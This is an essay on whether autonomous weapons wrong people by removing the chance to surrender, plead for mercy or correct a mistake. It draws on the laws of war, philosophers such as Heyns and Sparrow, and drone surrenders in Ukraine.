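# Pleading with a machine for one's life, and whether the loss of a hearing makes its lethal decisions worse than human ones

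## What a person about to be killed can ask for, and of whom

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Most objections to them concern results: they may hit civilians, nobody may be held responsible for their mistakes, and armed groups and criminals may get hold of them. Another objection concerns the person about to be killed, who can sometimes surrender to a human attacker, beg for his life or explain that there has been a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, wrote in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that a person facing a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". He thought autonomous weapons would remain objectionable even if they came to choose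 targets better than soldiers do. How much the loss of this appeal supports his view depends on what the person can ask for, and of whom.

### The trench case

A man with a wounded leg lies alone in a trench, speaking and gesturing to an armed drone that hovers above him. In the first case, he is a soldier who throws his rifle away and raises his hands to surrender. In the second, he is a soldier who keeps his rifle beside him and begs the drone to let him go home, but does not offer to surrender. His wound must be light enough here that he could still shoot, because the laws of war already protect a soldier whose wounds have left him defenceless. In the third, he is not a soldier. Troops forced him to carry food and water to the position, and he tells the drone this.

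In May 2023, a Russian soldier running through the trenches from Ukrainian drones in Bakhmut stopped and tried to communicate with one of them by hand gestures. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* that the drone's pilot spared him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. The commander said the unit held back because the man had thrown away his weapon and signalled surrender. The pilot said he decided to spare the soldier after watching his pleas, because he "still felt sorry for him." The commander took the gestures as a surrender, which he was obliged to accept, while the pilot took them as a plea for mercy, which he was free to refuse.

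### Claims, pleas, hearings and appeals

The surrendering soldier and the forced carrier each claim that killing them would be wrong or unlawful. Saying "I surrender" nearly makes the claim true, because a soldier who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender is thereby out of the fight. The carrier's "I am a civilian" was already true or false before he spoke, so whoever hears it needs some way to check it. The begging soldier asks someone who is permitted to kill him not to do it. This is a plea for mercy rather than a claim, and he could make it even if he conceded every legal point.

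A hearing is a chance to put one's case, before the decision, to a decider who must consider it. An appeal is a request that a second decider review the decision. (English speakers also talk of "appealing to someone's humanity", but that is a plea for mercy.)

A claim, a hearing and an appeal can each occur without the others. A man who shouts his surrender at a drone without a microphone has made a claim but had no hearing. A person can also have a hearing and say nothing in it. *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that in January 2026 Ukrainian guardsmen used a loudspeaker on a drone to tell four Russians in a dugout how to surrender. The four came out, but their chance to respond would have been just as real if they had stayed inside and kept silent. If a pilot weighs everything a man tells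 him and nobody above him can review the decision, the man has a hearing but no appeal. He has an appeal without a hearing if the pilot decides without taking in a word and a commander then agrees to look again, though there is seldom time for that in the trenches.

### Why a soldier who threatens nobody is still a lawful target

The begging soldier has only a plea because the laws of war let his enemies kill him for his status as a soldier. Human rights law, which governs the police, allows deadly force only against a person who poses an immediate lethal threat. Commanders in war, as Heyns explains, may target whole categories of people by status or conduct. Maya Brehm's 2019 briefing for the British organisation Article 36 lists these categories as members of a state's armed forces, members of an organised armed group whose continuing function is to fight, and civilians only for as long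 as they take a direct part in the fighting. One reason for so harsh a rule is that an army fights as a body. A soldier asleep tonight may join tomorrow's assault, so an enemy who had to wait for each man to become dangerous would often have to let him shoot first. Another is that uniforms are easier to see than intentions, and a rule based on guesses about individual threat would blur the line between soldiers and civilians that keeps civilians safer. In return, the same laws let the soldier kill enemy soldiers without being a murderer. The rule doesn't depend on guilt, so the man in Bakhmut, who had managed a liquor store until the army drafted him, was as lawful a target as any volunteer.

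The permission to kill a soldier lapses when he is hors de combat, "out of the fight" through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness. It is less settled whether the permission has other limits. Brehm mentions the "kill or capture" controversy over whether an attacker may always kill a member of the armed forces who is not hors de combat. If the answer is no, and a soldier whom the enemy could easily capture already has some protection, then part of what looks like begging in the trench is a claim to that protection.

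### Which weapons are autonomous

Every drone in the Ukrainian episodes told here is a remotely operated weapon, meaning that a human at a distance decides each attack. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for, the chair explained in a United Nations transcript. In November states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous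 Weapons Threat* (2026) points to growing reports that armies already test and deploy these weapons.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selecting a target without human intervention distinguishes an autonomous weapon from one that merely delivers force against a target a human has already chosen. Suppose a pilot picks out the man in the trench on the screen and the drone then flies the last stretch by itself. On Sari's account the weapon is not autonomous, because a human chose the target, yet if the man raises his hands during those last seconds there may be nobody to notice. Those seconds can matter, as they did in a case reported in 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* describes a pilot who was already flying at a Russian infantryman when the man raised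 his hands. The pilot chose not to kill him and used the drone to escort him to Ukrainian positions.

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander can turn off at will. The gun still counts as autonomous because it selects and engages targets on its own. The off switch helps a surrendering soldier only if someone is watching when he surrenders.

### Four deciders

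When a human pilot watches the man in the trench by camera, surrender is the strongest plea, because the pilot can see raised hands on a screen and must respect them. The pilot can also see a soldier begging, but no rule obliges him to weigh what he sees, so the soldier has no hearing in the strict sense. Censor.NET's *Devout occupier drops to his knees before Ukrainian drone* describes such a man on the Kupiansk front, who knelt in a field, crossed himself repeatedly and clasped his hands at the drone above him. His fate is not reported. The forced carrier is probably worst placed. He is owed consideration, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and must treat a person as protected in case of doubt, but he would need words to explain that he was forced, since no gesture conveys it.

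Pilots also differ in whether they look at the faces of the people they target. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Find a New Way to Surrender* quotes one Ukrainian operator telling NBC News, "We see their faces." A Ukrainian programme advises Russians who want to surrender to begin by making eye contact with the drone. Another operator, who served until 2023, told the Kyiv Independent that his basic rule was never to look at their faces, since a face might stay with him for life; Ta Nea's *«Μην κοιτάτε τον εχθρό στο πρόσωπο»* (2026) retells his account. A man pleading with that pilot would have had little more chance of being heard than if he had pleaded with a machine. For the winter of 2025–26, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted just over 100 surrenders through drone units and 88,898 Russians "eliminated" by drones. These are a belligerent's own figures, and they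 do not show how many of the dead tried to surrender or plead, but they make it hard to treat the pilot who dropped the note as typical.

A machine that cannot receive a plea could replace the pilot. One existing weapon, the Israeli Harpy, circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library and dives on a match. Sari notes that it aborts if the radar stops emitting. A radar crew can therefore save itself by switching off the radar, but it cannot surrender to the weapon. A similar machine built to attack people might look for human shapes or body heat, and it would not distinguish between the three men in the trench. It would still spare all three if its programmers had told it to pass over anybody who lies still, but none of them would have had a hearing.

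A machine whose decisions can be changed by speech and gestures would treat the three differently. It could hold fire at the sight of raised hands. The carrier might do better with it than with the pilot if it has a microphone and can handle his language, because it could ask who sent him and what he was carrying. Even if it registered every word the begging soldier said, it could spare him only if the people who built it had allowed it to spare lawful targets.

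The last decider is a machine that refers the case to a human, with its pictures and sound, before it acts. The machine initiates the referral, whereas the man in the trench has to make an appeal himself. How much referral helps him depends on what triggers it. A machine set to refer apparent surrenders would refer a man with his hands up, but might never refer one who begs with a rifle beside him. A machine that referred every case would in practice be a remotely operated weapon. Sari lists returning control to a human as one way to meet the legal duties that arise after activation, but calls it operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack.

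There are people behind all of these machines, including the commander who activated the weapon and the engineers who set its rules, but it is hard to treat the man's request as addressed to them because they cannot have considered him in particular. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon may decide which categories of people it should attack and how certain a match must be. The people responsible can have considered cases like his, and can have ordered the machine never to fire on raised hands, but the machine selects this particular man later.

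### Three readings of the complaint

Taken literally, Heyns's sentence about having no way to appeal to the enemy's humanity covers only the begging soldier, because such an appeal is a plea for mercy. The worry behind the sentence is broader and can be understood in quite different ways.

The worry may be about accuracy. A person who can speak can correct a mistake, so a weapon that takes in nothing he says will kill more people whom nobody may kill. Heyns discusses such errors under the question "can they do it?", and Brehm under the heading of targeting the wrong people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded and surrendering soldiers,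 and it proposes a ban on such use. The worry about accuracy is a prediction about how machines will compare with humans. Heyns insists that the standard is what humans do in the same situation, and he calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low". If a machine noticed raised hands more reliably than tired pilots do, accuracy would count in the machine's favour.

The complaint may instead be that the killing wrongs the target even when the decision is correct. Heyns asks "should they do it?", and Brehm writes of targeting people wrongly, which concerns how and why someone becomes a target, whatever the result. Better sensors would not resolve this complaint. But unlike the accuracy reading, it requires the premise that somebody owed the target consideration before killing him. Heyns defends the premise partly by comparison with mandatory death sentences. An obvious problem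 is that a soldier under artillery fire has no chance to plead either. Anyone who holds this view has to say that gunners wrong their targets in the same way, or explain why it matters that a machine selected the target.

Alternatively, autonomous weapons may make the world worse without wronging anyone. A pilot who spares a begging enemy gives him something he had no right to. If autonomous weapons end such mercy, something good is lost, but the soldiers who die have not been denied anything they were owed. Heyns's remark that these weapons "will make the world a bleaker place" fits this reading, as does his argument from hope. But he also thinks that the prospect of such a death affects the dignity of each person who faces it, which brings him closer to saying that the targets are wronged.

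The complaint may succeed on one of these readings and fail on another, and the result may differ among the three men. For the soldier with his hands up, the complaint is almost entirely about accuracy, because killing him is unlawful and a human who ignored his hands would wrong him in the same way. For the begging soldier, accuracy is irrelevant because killing him was lawful, so any objection has to rest on what he was owed or on what the world has lost. The carrier mostly wants whoever or whatever decides to get a fact right. If a machine spares him only because he happened to be lying still, he survives, and it is doubtful that he still has a complaint.

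## Surrender, a request that must be granted

The soldier in the trench who throws away his rifle and raises his hands gains legal protection. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat (out of the fight). A soldier is hors de combat if he has been captured, is disabled by wounds, or clearly expresses an intention to surrender. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

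The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the rule also binds it as custom, in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, bases the rule's customary status on the many military manuals that contain it, and notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court makes a breach a war crime. The ban covers people whom the attacker ought to recognise as out of the fight, even if he doesn't. An army therefore breaks the rule if its pilot overlooks a man's raised hands that a reasonably careful pilot would have seen, although a court would generally convict the pilot only if he knew that the man had surrendered.

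Surrender used to be a plea for mercy. In ancient Rome, Buchan writes, the victor was free to kill or enslave soldiers who gave themselves up. Medieval knights recognised a duty to spare an enemy who yielded, but they owed it only to other knights within Christendom, so a common foot soldier could only hope to be spared. The code that Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863 forbade troops to refuse quarter, meaning to refuse to spare enemies who surrender. By about 1900 most legal writers accepted that nobody may kill an enemy who surrenders unconditionally.

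Buchan gives two reasons for the modern rule: there is no military need to kill a man who has stopped fighting, and killing him is an affront to human dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, adds that surrender saves lives on the winning side, because some of the winners would have died if the fighting had gone on. A pilot who knowingly kills the man with his hands up commits a crime, whether or not he pities him, while a pilot who ignores the begging soldier only withholds mercy.

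However, an attacker need not offer the enemy a chance to surrender before opening fire, Buchan finds, even if the enemy is hopelessly outgunned. One exception is that troops on the ground must give people who have parachuted from an aircraft in distress a reasonable opportunity to surrender. Some lawyers argue that human rights law demands more where a state controls the area, especially in civil wars, but the case law is contradictory. In an ordinary war between states, a soldier killed in his sleep has not lost a right to surrender, because Article 41 protects him only once he has signalled that he is surrendering. The article therefore does not support the idea that the law already guarantees soldiers a hearing before an attack.

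### What counts as a clear signal

Buchan proposes three conditions for an effective surrender. The person must do something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, the opposing force must reasonably be able to discern it, and he must submit unconditionally. On land, the usual sign is laying down a weapon and raising the hands. According to the official commentary on the Protocol, a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms even if he still has weapons on him. A machine that held fire only for unarmed men would therefore miss some valid surrenders.

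States disagree about what a white flag means. French and Belgian manuals treat it as a sign of surrender, while American and Canadian ones say that it shows, or may show, only a wish to negotiate. The British manual says that its only legal meaning is a wish to negotiate, but adds that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small parties display it. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender and were shot dead. One group of Argentines may have been giving up while another fired without knowing about the flag.

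The signs also vary with the kind of unit. Tank crews turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out. Submarines surface and fly a white flag, but aircraft have no agreed way to surrender in the air. Retreating does not count as surrender, so a soldier who runs from a drone remains a lawful target.

On Buchan's account, civilians who take no direct part in the fighting cannot surrender, because they already have the protection that surrender would give them. That would include the man whom troops forced to carry food to the trench. Raising his hands may still be his best chance, since a machine built to honour surrenders would hold fire at that gesture without having to identify him as a civilian.

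### From the signal to captivity

A person or machine must notice a surrender before granting it. In 2015, Sparrow thought software might soon identify enemy soldiers, for instance by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection. To recognise surrender, it would also have to detect that a soldier had dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands. Sparrow expected this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. His forecast is now partly out of date, because ordinary software can track people's limbs in live video, although smoke, darkness and poor image quality still cause problems, as they do for human pilots.

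The signal then has to be read in context. On Sparrow's analysis, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that only a negligent or unreasonable enemy could miss it. People are practised at reading such intentions, but sometimes they cannot tell. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, retell a case from the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Tamás Kaszás, an insurgent leader, was facing armed officers with a handgun hidden in his coat. Another man asked him to give it up, an argument followed, and when Kaszás drew the gun the officers shot him. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held that he had not clearly signalled a surrender. Nobody knows whether he drew the gun to use it or to hand it over, and a better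 camera would not have settled this.

Once the intention to surrender is clear, the attacker must stop firing at that person at once, although the battle around him may continue. The US law of war manual adds the condition that accepting the surrender must be feasible, meaning that the attacker can practically and safely take custody. Its example is an anti-aircraft crew that fires on one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before a second attacks. The second aircraft cannot land to take prisoners, so on the American view the gunners are not yet out of the fight. Jasutis and colleagues reject the condition because Article 41 does not contain it, and they object to the manual's word "offer" because it suggests that the attacker may decline. The dispute matters a great deal for drones because few of them can take anyone into custody. If feasibility is a condition, an army with nobody near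 enough to make the capture could argue that no one can surrender to its drones.

The last task is to keep the person safe until somebody takes him prisoner. A legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network explains that the ban on attacking people who are hors de combat is partly meant to cover this interval, because a soldier becomes a prisoner of war only when he comes into the enemy's power. Captors who cannot hold or evacuate their prisoners must release them unharmed, even if the prisoners may fight again. Jasutis and colleagues imagine four guards who are watching a building full of prisoners when their commander calls them back to the battle. The guards may leave the prisoners there, but they may not shoot them. By the same reasoning, a drone with a failing battery may have to fly away from a man who has surrendered, but it may not kill him just because nobody is there to capture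 him.

### Feigned surrender

A man who raises his hands may only be pretending to surrender. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, wounding or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting his trust in the protections of the law in order to betray it. Feigned surrender is a standard example. Other deceptions, such as camouflage and decoys, are lawful. Unlike these, a false surrender endangers a soldier because he obeyed the law and held his fire. It also endangers the next man who raises his hands, because the enemy now has a reason not to believe him.

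Jasutis and colleagues give several examples. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iraqis pretended to surrender in at least two ambushes and opened fire when US Marines approached. American troops then became far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who behaved in the wrong way while surrendering. In 2001 the head of Sri Lanka's army said his forces took so few prisoners from the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, because the Tigers mixed suicide bombers among the people surrendering, and few of his soldiers would risk accepting a surrender.

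Sparrow points out that a machine that accepted every surrender would be easy to fool. Troops could raise their hands whenever it arrived and pick up their rifles once it had gone. If they tricked it once, it would have to judge whether their next surrender was real. (Merely ceasing fire in the hope that the machine will pass by is not perfidy.) That judgment is harder when no troops are near enough to take prisoners. Sparrow thinks a man who surrenders to a drone in that situation may lawfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. An enemy who knows this may come to treat every surrender to a drone as a trick.

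However, a marine who walks towards a pair of raised hands risks his life if the surrender is false, whereas a drone that hovers and waits risks only itself. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) examines the case for autonomous weapons made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that designers can make robots take more risk than a soldier would in order to be surer of a target. An army could therefore program its machines to treat doubtful surrenders as sincere where a frightened man would shoot, though some of the men spared would go on to fight against it.

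### The unconscious soldier, the crippled ship and the beacon

Article 41 protects some people who cannot signal. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow describes a gravely wounded soldier who lies unconscious, away from his comrades. He may look much like a soldier lying in ambush, who is a lawful target. A warship that has lost its guns, or whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar or in infrared as one that is ready to fight. Humans can often tell the difference because they know how people behave in these situations. Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer doing so without human-level general intelligence.

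This is now easier to imagine, since current models can describe a scene and reason about what the people in it are probably doing. The pictures may still be ambiguous, but a human pilot has the same problem. One option is to wait for movement, which a cheap drone can do more safely than an infantryman, though neither can wait for long in a battle. A hearing would not help the unconscious man, however, because he makes no claim. He needs a decider that checks whether he can still fight without his having to say anything.

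Sparrow also considers giving every unit a surrender beacon, a transmitter that sends an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency, so that machines would not have to interpret other signs of surrender. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but much less so for every infantry unit in the world, and wildly implausible for militias and insurgents. Beacons would also fully solve the problem only if states agreed that no other sign counted as surrender to a machine, because otherwise the machine would still have to recognise raised hands. Under that agreement, a soldier whose beacon had broken, or who had become separated from it, would have no way to surrender. Even a working beacon would not help a soldier who passed out before switching it on.

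In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow says it is contestable whether a rule requiring soldiers to carry special equipment to surrender to machines would be acceptable. An army that fires on people who are plainly giving up comes close to denying quarter, but no system can guarantee that every attempt to surrender will succeed. The stronger objection seems to be that the rule would put the burden on the wrong people. Soldiers can now surrender by raising their hands, but they would have to buy and maintain equipment to keep that protection because their enemy had chosen a weapon that could not recognize the gesture.

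### Who decided in the surrenders so far

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka, an island off Kuwait, signalled surrender to a Pioneer, a small unarmed drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin. They knew that the ship tended to shell places the drone had flown over. The Americans watching the drone's pictures understood that the soldiers were surrendering.

In February 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter over Iraq radioed that two men it was pursuing wanted to surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. The advice resembles the feasibility condition in the US manual, but it was wrong if Jasutis and colleagues are right. The crew had recognised the signal and reported it, so perception was not the problem. A machine that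 recognised surrender perfectly but followed the same legal rule would also have killed the men.

Human pilots also made the decisions in the Ukrainian cases. One case was that of the man near Bakhmut in 2023, whose enemies took his gestures partly as surrender and partly as begging. Ground robots have since taken prisoners too. In the summer of 2025, two Russians put up their hands before Ukrainian ground robots and drones and followed orders, with no infantry present. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that a pilot controlled the machines from miles behind the front. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said it was the first time that robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, a claim that is hard to corroborate. He also said that a human must always make the final decision, because he doubted that a machine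 could tell friend from foe.

In January 2026 three Russians near Lyman surrendered to a ground robot. The manufacturer, DevDroid, publicised the case, and Dagens' *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukraine's drone forces* identifies the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade as the robot's operator. Dagens also describes a surrender in the Sumy region, which a Ukrainian brigade announced that March. Four Russians had crept about 26 kilometres through a gas pipeline. Drone crews attacked them and used smoke to drive them out of cover, and they came out with raised hands. In these cases the robot or drone relayed the surrender to a human operator and did not judge it.

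The largest number of prisoners came from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Donbas that ended in October 2026. Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russians there. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify the claim or the accompanying video. The video shows human soldiers guarding dozens of prisoners as they walk through a forest in single file. People in distant command centres controlled the robots used in the operation, some of which drones had dropped more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi* likewise describes remotely controlled ground vehicles, followed by small groups of troops. Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, credits infantry in armoured trucks with recapturing the ground.

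Petro Horbatenko, chief of staff of the corps that ran the operation, told NV that the Russians were encircled and starving, and that whole units gave up together with their officers (*Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, 2026). It would therefore be a stretch to call these men prisoners of robots. He also said that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering. If he is right, a captor with only a drone to send may be unable to protect a prisoner even after doing everything else correctly.

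A South Korean sentry gun may be the closest thing to a machine that judges surrender. Press reports said the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea, could recognise raised arms as surrender and hold its fire. Accounts differ on whether it could ever shoot without an operator's approval. A competitor, DoDAAM's Super aEgis II, warns people through a loudspeaker to turn back. DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that an operator now had to enter a password first because customers had asked for safeguards. A fixed gun on a closed border has a far easier task than a drone over a battlefield, since few people have any reason to be there and the gun always covers the same ground. Even so, the SGR-A1 would not have recognised a defector who ran towards it with his arms at his sides as surrendering.

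### When a weapon that misses surrender is unlawful

Many lawful weapons cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow's example is a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes before it strikes. If the ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that nobody had signalled surrender when the submarine fired. He describes an autonomous weapon as on a tight leash when it is used in a similar way, travelling fast or only a short distance and choosing among a few targets that a human is already observing. The person who launches it can check for surrender first, so the weapon does not need to recognise it.

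A weapon on a long leash roams for hours or even months and attacks whatever fits its target description. The person who launched it has little idea whether a given target has surrendered, and nobody else checks. Sparrow raises two objections to using such a weapon if it cannot reliably recognise surrender. First, if the duty to take precautions is owed to each person whose life is at stake, it may not be enough to calculate before launch that the weapon will probably not hit many people who have surrendered. Second, using the weapon may be too close to ordering that no quarter be given. That depends on whether the ban on such orders requires armies to preserve the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it on purpose. But anti-tank mines are lawful, and they cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow, who writes about ethics and leaves the law to others, admits that he remains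 conflicted.

The wording of Article 41 gives some reason to be less conflicted when the targets are people. Infantrymen surrender often enough that a commander who sends a weapon to hunt them over a wide area must expect some of them to try. If their hands are up in plain view, anyone who looked would recognise that they were out of the fight. The commander cannot excuse the attack by saying that his weapon could not detect this, because any army could then escape the duty by choosing weapons that detect less. It is therefore unlawful to use a machine that cannot recognise surrender against people who may surrender, unless a human watches for surrender until the strike can no longer reasonably be stopped. Attacks on submerged submarines or aircraft in flight raise the problem much less, because the people inside can seldom surrender.

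This objection is about how well a weapon performs, as is the doubt that machines can tell lawful from unlawful targets, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies as the critics' core objection. Sparrow considers three standards of reliability. A machine might have to match soldiers as they really behave, including the negligent ones and those who don't bother to look. It might have to do as well as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, or it might have to come close to perfection, on the ground that a man who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all. The lowest standard suits someone who cares only about reducing the number of deaths. It is hard to defend to the man in the trench, because his enemy owes him a reasonable effort whether it sends a pilot or a machine. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow thinks it reasonable to expect perfect compliance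 from human soldiers too, although they seldom manage it.

Better machines could meet any of these standards, and Sparrow himself sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated machine could not recognise surrender as humans do. If a drone detected the man's raised hands, held its fire and stayed overhead until troops arrived to take him prisoner, he would have received everything Article 41 entitles him to.

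## Mercy, a request that may be refused

The begging soldier in the trench asks for something that his enemy may refuse. Mercy here means sparing someone for their own sake when one may lawfully kill them. A pilot who accepts a surrender is not being merciful, because the law obliges him to accept it. Nor is a sniper who lets a patrol pass to keep his position hidden, because he is serving his own side. Motives can also be mixed. In April 1865, near the end of the American Civil War, the Union commander Ulysses S. Grant saw defeated Confederates escaping over a bridge and did not bring up his artillery. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) quotes his explanation that he "had not the heart" to fire on fleeing men, and that he hoped to capture them soon.

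Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty, like a large gift to a stranger. Mercy in war fits this definition awkwardly, because a soldier who spares an enemy may be breaking a duty to his own side. American military law allows the death penalty for a soldier who wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage or destroy enemy troops. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War, crept close to the Austrian lines one night and was about to shoot a young officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and he did not shoot, although he knew it was his duty to fire.

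Renic (2019), in *Battlefield Mercy*, argues that such an act can still be supererogatory. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a woman misses a lunch appointment because she stops at a car crash and offers the victim one of her kidneys. She had a duty to keep the appointment, but her offer still goes beyond duty. Renic thinks the same can be true of mercy if the enemy poses no immediate physical threat. Sparing a man who is about to shoot somebody would be unjust, and sparing one who is hors de combat is obligatory, so mercy applies to the people in between. During the 1991 Gulf War, British helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks before destroying them, to warn the crews and give them time to escape. The begging soldier in the trench probably belongs in this middle group too, because his rifle does not threaten a pilot miles away, though it may threaten the infantry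 who come later.

### Two thresholds

Heyns writes that an attack in war now has to pass two thresholds. It must be legal, and a human being must judge that force is necessary and warranted in that case. Autonomous weapons remove the second threshold. Soldiers sometimes hold back from a killing they see as lawful but awful, and Heyns expects that weapons calibrated to use all the force the law allows would kill people those soldiers would have spared.

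He concedes that most people who come under attack in modern war have no real chance to appeal to anyone. But nobody has yet ruled the possibility out completely, and he thinks even a faint possibility supports the hope people need. He points to psychologists who stress the importance of optimism, and to the place of hope in many religions and philosophies. On this view, if states accept autonomous weapons as a normal part of war, people may come to see the world as having less empathy and mercy, a loss that would also affect those who are never attacked.

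Heyns's example, taken from a newspaper, is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied B-17 bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for the Knight's Cross, a high decoration. Stigler instead escorted the bomber to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American philosopher Michael Walzer collected similar cases of "naked soldiers", in which a soldier had an enemy in his sights but would not shoot because the man was, for example, bathing or enjoying the sun. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire at a half-dressed man running along a parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell said that he was a poor shot, but also that he had come to shoot fascists and this man looked to him like a fellow creature. Walzer accepts that killing such men breaks no rule of war, but he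 thinks the refusals matter because the soldier recognises that the other man's life is worth as much as his own.

Hardly anyone in these stories asks for mercy. The man on the parapet did not plead with Orwell, and the Austrian officer was only smoking. One enemy soldier did ask, when the German officer Ernst Jünger was about to kill him in the First World War. He held out a photograph of himself with his family, and Jünger spared him. But mercy can also be given without a plea, so losing the chance of mercy means losing more than the chance to plead. If Heyns is right, even a soldier whom a machine kills in his sleep has lost that chance, because a human might have seen him and spared him.

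Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, puts less weight on hope. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) he describes these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made, so humans remain responsible for the killing. But the weapons remove the power to do otherwise at the moment of firing. A soldier can lower his gun because he pities the man in front of him, and Leveringhaus thinks people must keep this freedom to keep their humanity in war. He accepts that soldiers have no obligation to use it, and he thinks mercy may be inappropriate towards, for example, a genocidal militia about to commit a massacre.

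In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) focus on the soldier's freedom to choose, whatever the reason for the choice. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never require it, and they think this is one reason wars between armies do not become wars of total destruction. In a shorter piece for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, they warn that an army could program a weapon to attack every lawful target it identifies, which would in practice turn the permission into an order. They assume for the sake of argument that the machine obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do.

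International law leaves a soldier free to show mercy, but his own army may not. A commander can lawfully order a platoon to fire on sleeping men, and a soldier who refuses may go to prison. He can still refuse and accept the punishment if he thinks he should not obey. Replacing him with a machine that carries out every lawful order removes that last check, along with the possibility of mercy.

These arguments share three premises: that humans sometimes spare lawful targets, that autonomous weapons cannot, and that denying people under attack the chance to be spared wrongs them.

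### What moves soldiers to spare an enemy

There is little doubt that soldiers have sometimes spared enemies whom they could lawfully kill. Renic finds that they did so when the enemy was vulnerable, when they empathized with him, and when they reflected on what killing him would do to themselves. Vulnerability alone is not enough. In the war in which the British pilots circled over the tanks, Western forces bombarded retreating Iraqi troops for ten hours on what became known as the Highway of Death, killing about four hundred and losing nobody.

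Armies' efforts to suppress empathy are some of the best evidence that it restrains soldiers. Frank Crozier, a British brigadier in the First World War, thought the British soldier too kindly and wrote that it was necessary to "corrode his mentality". He found stories of German atrocities useful for this. What Renic calls self-reflection is harder to observe. J. Glenn Gray, a philosopher who had been a soldier, wrote that there are things a man dare not do, whatever his orders, because they would destroy something in him that he values more than his life.

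However, most of this evidence comes from memoirs, and a soldier is more likely to write about an enemy he spared than about one of many he shot. Nobody knows how many men in Orwell's position fired and thought no more about it.

Figures on how many soldiers fire in combat are disputed, and they do not measure mercy. After the Second World War, the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than about a quarter of riflemen used their weapons in a typical engagement. Writers have often cited this as proof that humans resist killing, though later historians found no sign that Marshall had collected the data he would have needed. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, reports that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, but in his source, 90 per cent is the share of American soldiers in Vietnam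 who shot at the enemy. A soldier who shoots at the enemy may aim high, and one who fires in most battles may still spare somebody in one of them. A soldier may also fail to fire because he is terrified or cannot see anyone.

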